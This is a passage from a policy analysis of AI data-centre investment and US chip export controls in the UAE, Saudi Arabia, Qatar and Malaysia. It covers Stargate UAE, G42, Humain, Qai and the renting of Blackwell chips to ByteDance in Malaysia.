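| Date | December 2026 | January 2028 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,265 | 2,021 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |

These estimates are based on the satellite image, company announcements and Epoch AI's expectations of which chips will be on sale when each building opens. The cost rises in line with the power, but the compute rises faster because Epoch AI expects later buildings to use newer chips. The last 800 megawatts would hold about 1.77 million H100-equivalents, or 2,210 per megawatt. The estimate of two million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt therefore assumes that the United States will keep allowing the latest chips into the UAE. Reuters reports a lower cost for the same gigawatt, $30 billion.

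Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt, January 2028, now looks too early. Its optimistic case assumed that work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings would start together in December 2025 and take a year and a half, and the median allowed for staggered starts. But in December 2026 Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase. If all eight buildings started that month and took as long as the first two, they would be complete in June 2028 and would then need commissioning. G42's own schedule is a better guide. In The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), the company expected to finish the gigawatt in five phases over three years, or by around October 2028.

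### How many chips the first part needs

The first two buildings need roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips, counting each as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 are about a third of that, enough for about 70 of the 200 megawatts. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring all 200 megawatts online, but the approved chips could not have done that alone.

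Even 35,000 chips would have been a large increase. Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had only a "couple of thousand", and compared the change to going from 5 to 250 kilometres an hour.

The July 2026 rule closed the gap for the first two buildings, but G42's licence-free access lasts only until 6 April 2027. If Epoch AI's figures are roughly right, seven-eighths of the cluster's compute will arrive after that date. The deadline must worry G42, which plans $30 billion of further construction, and it helps explain why the company has considered selling itself.

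### G42 leaves China

G42 began with close commercial links to China. It invested in Chinese technology firms and used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that the United States has blacklisted since 2019. After the New York Times reported on those links, an American lawmaker urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company denied the newspaper's allegations and claimed that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with American partners and not deal with Chinese companies. In an interview published by BNN Bloomberg (2024) in February, Peng Xiao said that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and had no further need for "any physical China presence".

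The change came later and was messier than that account suggests. G42, the UAE's main AI company, still had Huawei equipment to remove while it negotiated with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. Microsoft took a seat on G42's board, and G42 moved computing work to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A year before the two presidents announced the campus, the companies also signed a binding agreement, backed by the American and Emirati governments, that gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

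G42's past continued to cause trouble for partners such as Cerebras, the Californian chip company that helped to train some of the UAE's models. G42 was Cerebras's biggest customer and had bought a 1 per cent stake in the company for $40 million in 2021. US regulators' scrutiny of the relationship delayed Cerebras's initial public offering. By December 2025, Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025).

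G42's next concession went further than an audit. In February 2026 Helberg told Congress that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. He called the system unprecedented and suggested extending it to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

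Such a system could address the concern about remote access better than counting racks does, if it shows who is behind each account. But it is meant to catch forbidden users, so it would not flag an approved American company training a dangerous model. G42 has a separate safety framework for its own AI development, which does not cover OpenAI's work on the campus.

### A national champion with American owners

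In July 2026, days after the UAE rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Two American companies, Microsoft and Silver Lake, already held shares in G42, as did Mubadala. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Bloomberg also reported a possible sale of a majority stake to American companies. G42 could instead set up a new company in the United States. It has made no final decision, and a spokesman declined to comment.

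Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would make BIS less likely to refuse it chips, but would not give it a right to them. BIS can take any name off its list of approved entities, including an American one, and has not settled whether majority American ownership would be enough. TNW therefore overstates what G42 would gain when it argues that a sale would turn a licence into a property right because an American-owned G42 would no longer have to renew its permission.

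The talks also raise the question of what the UAE means by "sovereign" AI. Among other things, governments use the word to mean that data and machines stay on national territory, under national law. An American-owned G42 could still offer most of that, since its data centres would remain in Abu Dhabi and the government could inspect, tax or close them. But the company would also be more exposed to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, US courts can order providers within their jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. G42's customers include Emirati government bodies, and the company has opened a European arm and announced data centres in France and Italy. Customers who chose G42 to reduce their dependence on American companies might see less reason to stay.

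Sovereignty can also mean that the country decides who uses the machines and for what. The UAE has already given up much of this power by accepting American rules on who may use them. A third meaning is being able to carry on if a foreign supplier withdraws. By that measure, the campus would depend on American suppliers whoever owned G42. Its existing chips would keep working for some years, but only American companies could supply comparable replacements. If the UAE sold a majority of G42, it would mainly lose control over the company's strategy, senior appointments and choice of customers.

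Abu Dhabi could limit the loss by putting only the data centres into an American vehicle and keeping G42's models and government business in Emirati hands. It could also negotiate a veto over some decisions. Either arrangement might still meet the American condition. OpenAI's programme for governments, which includes Stargate UAE, offers to help them "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", but for the UAE, coordination has so far meant accepting American decisions about suppliers, users and perhaps owners.

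### MGX buys into the industry

MGX gives Abu Dhabi a different route into AI, through stakes in companies abroad. Its first fund raised $49 billion, and Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that it wants more than $100 billion in assets across every part of the industry, from chips and data centres to models. Its stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spread the risk, since Abu Dhabi profits if any of the three does well. They do not give it control, because a minority shareholder can sell its shares or withhold new money but cannot tell a developer how to train or test a model. MGX's large paper gain on Anthropic is good evidence of its skill or luck as an investor, but little evidence of influence.

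The firm may have more influence over data centres. In July 2026 a consortium that includes MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion including debt, and committed a further $5 billion. *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026) names the asset management arm of the Australian bank Macquarie among the sellers. If such deals count as matching investments, it matters how the two governments count them, because the $40 billion bought an existing company from its previous owners, only the additional $5 billion is likely to pay for new capacity, and MGX is one buyer among several.

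MGX is also considering a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*, which cites unnamed sources. DayOne operates the large site in Johor, Malaysia, whose estimated compute is more than twice what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will hold. A deal could give an Emirati investor a share in more AI infrastructure in Malaysia than the UAE currently has at home. It would also be politically awkward, because DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and the UAE has promised Washington to cut its AI ties with China.

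### The March 2026 strikes

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Amazon runs its regional services from groups of data centres so that customers can withstand the loss of one. This arrangement is meant mainly for fires and power cuts, and works much less well when one attacker can hit several sites in the same war. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's status page still listed disrupted services in the region six months later.

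In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. A data centre is also an easy target because it is large, cannot move, and depends on cooling equipment and power connections that are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that two neighbouring buildings will contain $7.6 billion of property.

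Work on the campus nevertheless continued. State-backed companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But Emirati officials began to review the design soon after the first attacks. People involved told Reuters that, under the revised plan, the Stargate gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection, while the other four gigawatts would probably go to sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The land around Abu Dhabi is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east, have mountain ranges.

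The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics. Blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling are also likely. G42 told Reuters that the project was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review, without confirming or denying the report. The information about the changes comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what it would cost.

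Insurance is a less visible problem. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so a data-centre owner has to buy separate cover or bear the loss. Before 2026, Gulf governments could present such damage as a remote risk. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Insurers and lenders now have three damaged data centres to consider when they set terms. If private cover becomes too expensive, the Emirati state may have to guarantee the buildings, adding to what it contributes under the deal.

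Spreading chips across several sites also makes it harder to train frontier models. Training requires many thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Developers can train across sites, but they need very fast links and more complicated software. Answering users' questions is far easier to split up because each request needs only a small group of chips. A scattered campus would therefore suit a regional AI service better than the largest training runs, unless the UAE also built the links.

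The strikes also complicate the case for American ownership of G42. An American parent company makes it easier for G42 to get chips, but the data centres Iran targeted in March belonged to an American company. Selling a majority of G42 would not stop Iran from targeting the Abu Dhabi campus, so the UAE would still have to defend it.

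## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: state funds as builders of AI

Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE, where G42 has existed since 2018. It began with money from its Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned pool of investments usually funded by oil and gas revenue. PIF founded Humain and paid for most of its early growth. It did not have to wait for customers before paying for very large data centres, as a private investor normally would. Humain buys chips, builds data centres and takes stakes in foreign start-ups that agree to use those data centres. Other state bodies lend it money or buy its services.

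State backing gets an industry going quickly. Humain was barely six months old when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned it three times on an earnings call (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). But because the state owns Humain, lends to it and buys from it, it is hard to judge the demand for its products outside Saudi Arabia.

### Investment in exchange for using Saudi data centres

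Humain plans a venture fund that will invest only in companies that bring computing or staff to Saudi Arabia. Mohammed Soliman, an adviser at McLarty Associates, told Hancock that the approach was "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund was first meant to hold $10 billion. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, now expects it to launch by the end of 2026, possibly at a larger size.

Luma AI, a Californian video-generation start-up, shows how the exchange works. In November 2025 Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma that valued the company at more than $4 billion. Luma opened a regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia and planned to start using Saudi computing in early 2026. Its chief executive, Amit Jain, told Semafor that the US government's approval of Humain's first 35,000 Blackwell chips had removed "the biggest uncertainty". Luma was also negotiating to sell its technology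 to PIF and the companies it owns.

This is weak evidence of demand for Saudi data centres, although Semafor called it an early sign that they would find users. Humain both invests in Luma and supplies it, so some of the $900 million may return to Humain as payment for computing. A company without Saudi money might have chosen differently. Luma also wanted the capacity for inference (running a finished model for users), which is easier to move between countries than training. The interview is better evidence that doubts about chip licences had been putting customers off.

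Two customers that appeared in October 2026 are better evidence of demand, provided Humain is not financing them too. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). An unnamed American customer is to get another 50 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nebius will have to find its own users for whatever capacity it rents.

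### Humain's targets and its sites

In September 2026 Humain aimed for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. By November the 2030 target had risen to 3 gigawatts, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The new figure may include cooling and other overheads that the old one left out, but those would not explain a rise of almost 60 per cent.

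Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, an average increase of less than 100 MW a year. Humain alone would have to add roughly 700 MW a year to reach 3,000 MW by the end of 2030.

Its biggest site is at Oxagon, an industrial zone in the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes the same 100 MW as part of a 360 MW data centre. Nebius plans to use this data centre, which should open in phases from the last quarter of 2027.

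In October 2026, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100 MW data centre at Al-Saad in Riyadh, with an option to double its capacity. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the engineering and construction contract at about $1 billion. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, servers and networks would add about $2.6 billion.

The status of the Dammam site, on the Gulf coast, is unclear. In August 2025 Amin told Bloomberg that Humain's first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in early 2026 with up to 100 MW each. If Luma moved in on schedule, Humain probably had some capacity by early 2026, either its own or rented. But Humain has not shown that it has 200 MW running, which would be close to half of the national total.

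### Signed, licensed and built

Humain and its partners signed most of their large agreements in 2025. The table also includes Amazon's separate Saudi cloud region, a group of data centres for general business computing.

| Partner | What it signed or announced | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Amazon | 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh (2025) | Humain has US approval for 35,000 chips across all its projects |
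| xAI | 500 MW data centre with Nvidia chips (2025) | Announced |
| AMD | $10 billion and 500 MW over five years (2025) | Small systems for businesses launched in August 2026 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 (2025) | Announced |
| Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips (October 2026) | First chips planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon alone | $5.3 billion cloud region (2024) | Opening planned for December 2026 |

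Soliman estimates in a Middle East Institute memo that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 150,000 chips for Riyadh would draw about 300 MW, and the four deals from 2025 would add up to about 1.5 gigawatts. The 35,000 chips the United States has approved for Humain would draw about 70 MW. Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years, more than eleven times as many. Those would draw only about 800 MW, so the rest of the 2030 target depends on further purchases or on customers that bring their own chips.

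Humain's October 2026 order from Nvidia is much smaller than the earlier announcements and more believable. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives a delivery schedule, with Blackwell Ultra chips from late 2026 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. The number of chips would fit within the existing approval if Humain has not already used much of it. But that approval was for Blackwell chips, and Humain may need another for Rubin.

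AMD's 500 MW looks further off. In August, Humain and AMD launched "AI in a Box" for companies that are starting to use AI and do not want to invest in large-scale infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). The product could attract Saudi oil companies, banks and manufacturers, but it will not fill a 500 MW data centre. Amazon's cloud region may be the first of these projects to serve many users. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, reported in September that the region would have three groups of data centres and let customers keep their data in Saudi Arabia.

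### The turn to outside money

By 2026 PIF was telling its companies to rely less on state capital, and Humain began to look for other funding. Amin wants to list its shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would lower Humain's borrowing costs by giving it audited accounts and a public credit record. He also thought the timing was a problem, because Humain would face public investors during construction, with most of its spending still to come. Before listing, Humain hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres from Saudi and foreign investors.

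The money that has arrived is from other parts of the Saudi state. In October 2025, Aramco, the national oil company, signed a non-binding outline to buy a "significant minority stake" in Humain, Zawya reported. *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the sale closed on 1 November 2026, giving Aramco 49 per cent and leaving PIF with 51. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other assets, and plans to use Humain's services in its operations. The Saudi government and PIF own nearly all of Aramco, so the purchase eases the strain on PIF without bringing in an investor independent of the state.

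A week later Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, another state lender. They are the first under a January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion to finance 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that about $293 million is for chips to fill some 25 MW, and about $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt.

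Nexithon reads this as a bet that electricity connections, rather than chips, will soon be scarce. That is plausible, but the grid loan commits Humain to very little, since it is about 1 per cent of what a gigawatt of AI data centres costs on Epoch AI's estimate. The chip loan would cover less than half of the roughly $650 million needed for 25 MW of servers and networks.

Three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion at the same rate. Aramco's cash, the state loans and the hoped-for $2.5 billion fund total less than $6 billion, about 5 per cent of that cost. Customers may pay for their own chips, and banks may lend against long leases. Alvarez & Marsal expects Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion to need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if companies deliver only about half of the capacity they have announced. Lenders will want to see signed customers before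 they provide that much.

### American shareholders and chip access

Soliman thinks Humain wants outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. American shareholders could help Humain get export licences, though their investment alone would not exempt it from needing them. Investors would have a reason to lobby for the licences, and a New York listing would force the company to publish information about its owners and finances that US officials could check.

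Aramco's purchase makes this harder. PIF and Aramco now hold all of Humain's shares, so Americans can buy in only if one of them sells or Humain issues new shares, and an American majority would require PIF to give up control. Aramco may also worry American officials. Kahn notes that the company has spoken openly about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's, and that some security experts already had concerns about Saudi agreements with China on defence technology. Running a Chinese model does not give China access to American chips, but it will not help Humain win over critics in Congress.

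### Qatar obtains more chips with less construction

Qatar's approach suggests that a company may not need American owners to get advanced chips from the United States. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, launched a national AI company called Qai in December 2025. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 of them can go to Qai, which the Qatari state owns. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

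Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE each received in 2025. Comparing the national companies is fairer, and the allowance for Qatar's Qai is nearly three times that for Saudi Arabia's Humain. The UAE has since gained licence-free access for G42 until at least April 2027, so Saudi Arabia now has the least favourable known terms of the three. Qatar accepted conditions on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips will be in American-run data centres, which gives the US government another way to monitor them.

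The allowance is far larger than anything Qatar has built. At Soliman's rate, 300,000 chips would need about 600 MW. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reports that Qai is installing its first advanced chips with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre operator. MEEZA's latest deal to supply cloud and AI customers, worth 444 million riyals (about $122 million), covers 3.6 MW, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*.

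Qai's main investment partner is the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, with which it announced a $20 billion joint venture in December 2025. The venture can invest outside Qatar, and one of its largest known projects is in England. It will help to finance a data centre of more than a gigawatt at Drax, a power station in Yorkshire, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026) gives the investment as £2.5 billion, less than a tenth of what a gigawatt with chips would cost. Humain uses its investments to bring computing into Saudi Arabia, whereas here Qatar is paying for computing in Britain. Qatar may earn a good return, but Britain will host and regulate the site.

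### Are there enough customers?

Sceptics can point out that Humain's two newest customers together account for 100 MW, about 3 per cent of its 2030 target, and that one of the agreements is preliminary. The 500 MW announced for xAI would be five times as much, but a year later there is little sign of it. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 also make long leases harder to sell. Dammam is less than 300 kilometres from the Iranian coast. Oxagon is over 1,000 kilometres away, which gives more warning of an attack, but it is still within range.

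Humain's supporters say the kingdom has cheap energy and quick permits, so it can serve AI models for 30 per cent less than data centres in the United States. Cheap electricity alone cannot account for a saving that large. A gigawatt of computing, with its cooling, would use about 11 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost around $0.9 billion at a typical American industrial price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The servers and networks cost $26 billion and last perhaps five years, which works out to over $5 billion a year. Even free electricity would therefore save less than 15 per cent. The rest would have to come from cheaper construction or from a state that accepts low returns. Getting a large power connection quickly could matter more to customers than the price of power, if Saudi Arabia can deliver on time.

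Alvarez & Marsal makes a different case for growth, which is that Saudi Arabia has little data-centre capacity for its population. Government bodies must prefer cloud services, data laws favour local storage, and the big cloud companies increasingly lease buildings in new markets. This is a good case for growth up to about 1.8 gigawatts, which would give the kingdom's roughly 36 million people the Emirati level of around 50 watts each. That is close to Humain's old target for 2030. To fill 6 gigawatts, Humain would need far more foreign demand than it has found so far.

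## Malaysia and Indonesia: hosting both American and Chinese firms

Malaysia filled its data centres without making a deal like the UAE's. Most of its companies needed no American licence for advanced chips until November 2026, so the government had little to negotiate for, and private developers rented space to any firm that wanted it. Both American and Chinese firms moved in, especially to Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Indonesia has done the same on a smaller scale.

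### How Johor became a hub

Singapore was the region's main location for data centres, with good undersea cables and many corporate customers, but it has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. In 2019 it stopped approving new data centres, and resumed in 2022 only under tight limits. Johor had cheap industrial land, access to a national grid with spare generating capacity, and a location close enough to serve Singaporean customers with almost no delay. The state attracted $35 billion of investment after the moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

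Malaysia's approved data-centre investment grew from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The 2026 figure was 44 per cent of all the investment Malaysia approved in those six months.

Much of Malaysia's approved data-centre capacity does not exist yet. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), which is more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024. But the 117 are approved projects, and only 55 were operating (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Teoh puts the country's data-centre capacity at 1.4 GW, about a seventeenth of the minister's figure.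 The DayOne site in Johor, at an estimated 473 MW, would be around a third of Teoh's figure.

A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that one reason for the gap is that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need, to lock in the price. The profit from future demand could outweigh the penalty for not using it. The manager thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen" under the new American rules. He is a single anonymous source, but his explanation is plausible given the numbers.

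Electricity supply could limit the growth of data centres in Johor even if many projects fail. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40 per cent of the state's electricity demand by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026).

Water worries residents more, although data centres take a small share of it so far. The operators of Johor's 19 active centres requested 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million, or 1.05 per cent of its output. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) presents the lower figure as actual use, but Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) specifies that it is the approved supply. Officials blame drought and El Niño for the state's low dam levels. Residents of southern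 Johor nevertheless protested against a data-centre complex in 2026, the first such protests in the country.

### Who uses the machines

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so nobody outside the industry knows exactly who they are. Industry figures told Teoh that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the share at more than 45 per cent, based on known owners and tenants. Her main estimate for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia together is 32 per cent, rising to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

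Most data centre operators in the region own the building and its power supply and rent space to companies that bring in their own chips. The two largest operators with Chinese links are Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American private equity firm Bain Capital, and DayOne. Bridge rents to ByteDance, and DayOne also depends heavily on ByteDance. Alibaba is another big Chinese user. The American companies Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions in Malaysia, and OpenAI is taking space there.

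Nvidia sets stricter rules on Chinese customers than Malaysian law does. It requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer, according to Teoh. One of these partners is YTL, the Malaysian group behind the ILMU language model.

### Suspected smuggling

Chinese companies can use restricted computing power by accessing it remotely, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026, or through diversion, the illegal shipping of chips on to China.

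The first big diversion case began in Singapore. In early 2025, police there arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Singaporean authorities did not know whether they had stayed there. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

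Late that year The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips from data centres in South-east Asia. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme, so The Decoder goes too far in concluding that the report proved Washington's concerns justified. The report also does not show that the chips came from Malaysia.

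Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, is the most important case for Malaysia because it has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. American authorities see a "significant risk" that the blacklisted companies diverted hardware, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, which would be renting out chips rather than smuggling them if that is all the company did.

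The Malaysian government was slow to take the case seriously. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had formally asked for one. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, which probably makes such checks harder, because officials have no licence records to compare with the chips in the buildings.

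### The permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia does control exports of advanced AI chips. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry issued a directive under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's main export-control law. The directive also covers shipments that pass through Malaysia, and its list of chips largely copies the American one.

The directive's legal text is narrower than the permit requirement the government described, which covered all American AI chips leaving the country. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that exporters must notify the ministry 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether to allow the shipment under a permit. An application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so an exporter of Nvidia chips also needs approval from the United States.

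A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with anyone engaged in such work. The Act punishes serious offences with long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit, but Baker McKenzie questions how far the ministry can apply the rule to sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. An exporter that sends chips to a Chinese chatbot developer could argue that it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons and so had nothing to report.

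In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the directive. The WTO (2026) entry lists it as in force and cites a 2004 UN Security Council resolution meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The citation fits the narrow reading of the directive. The directive applies only to the movement of chips, so it does not cover renting them.

### ByteDance's rented chips

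The largest known rental deal became public in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, run by the cloud company Aolani. At 72 chips each, the systems would contain about 36,000 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. It had already been renting older H100 chips from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025.

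Aolani's plan to rent Blackwell chips to ByteDance was slightly larger than the purchase of 35,000 that the United States had licensed for G42 four months earlier. Both come to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. In three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, ByteDance's chips could do about 5.5 × 10^26 eight-bit operations, some 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Aolani needed no licence to rent out the chips. To get a similar number, G42 had accepted American conditions and sold its Chinese investments, which, as The Decoder notes, included a stake in ByteDance.

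The deal complied with the rules as most companies understood them in March 2026. BIS was not yet enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia and did not treat renting as an export. Aolani, based in Singapore with a Cayman Islands holding company, has no known Chinese parent. An Nvidia spokesman told the Journal that the rules allowed such clouds "by design". In its November 2026 rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

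The November rule ends this arrangement unless BIS licenses it. The full cluster would supply about 120 times the computing power that an operator may provide to a Chinese company without a licence. If Aolani was already above the limit, it must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. It also needs a licence to import more chips, because it is not American. The exemption for recommender systems would let ByteDance use chips in Malaysia to recommend TikTok videos, but it does not cover the research and AI services ByteDance had planned. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

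It is unclear how much of the cluster Aolani has installed. Days after BIS published the rule, banks paused a loan for chips that ByteDance was to use (The Business Times, *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, 2026). *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) names Aolani as the borrower. At around $70,000 a chip, the US$480 million loan would pay for nearly 7,000 chips, about a fifth of the planned total.

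### Malaysia's response

Malaysia did not contest the rule. Johari said that data centres should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to ask the United States how licensing would work for operators that serve third parties, and then to inform all 117 approved projects. He objected only to the smuggling allegations, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and that "we cannot simply accuse".

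On 24 November the ministry went further and had the investment agency advise every data centre not to host, lease space to or serve the seven newly blacklisted companies, which the United States had barred from buying chips.

Banks may do more than either government to enforce the rule, because an operator willing to risk a dispute with BIS may not be willing to risk its access to credit. Even before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added chip-export terms to a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge. Faisal reports that the new clause could let the lenders declare a default if Bridge breaks American export rules. Some lenders may also ask to see a US licence before they release money for chips, as The Business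 Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported in December.

Malaysia had already signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, when President Trump visited Kuala Lumpur. In return for limits on American tariffs, it promised to align with US export controls on sensitive technology, including those that the United States adopts alone, and to stop its companies from undermining them. These commitments apply whether or not the technology is linked to weapons, so they go much further than the July 2025 directive.

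It is doubtful that the agreement's terms are now legally binding. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia its main reason to sign. But the United States can still impose its terms on chips without the agreement, since it can refuse to license them.

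### Indonesia as an alternative

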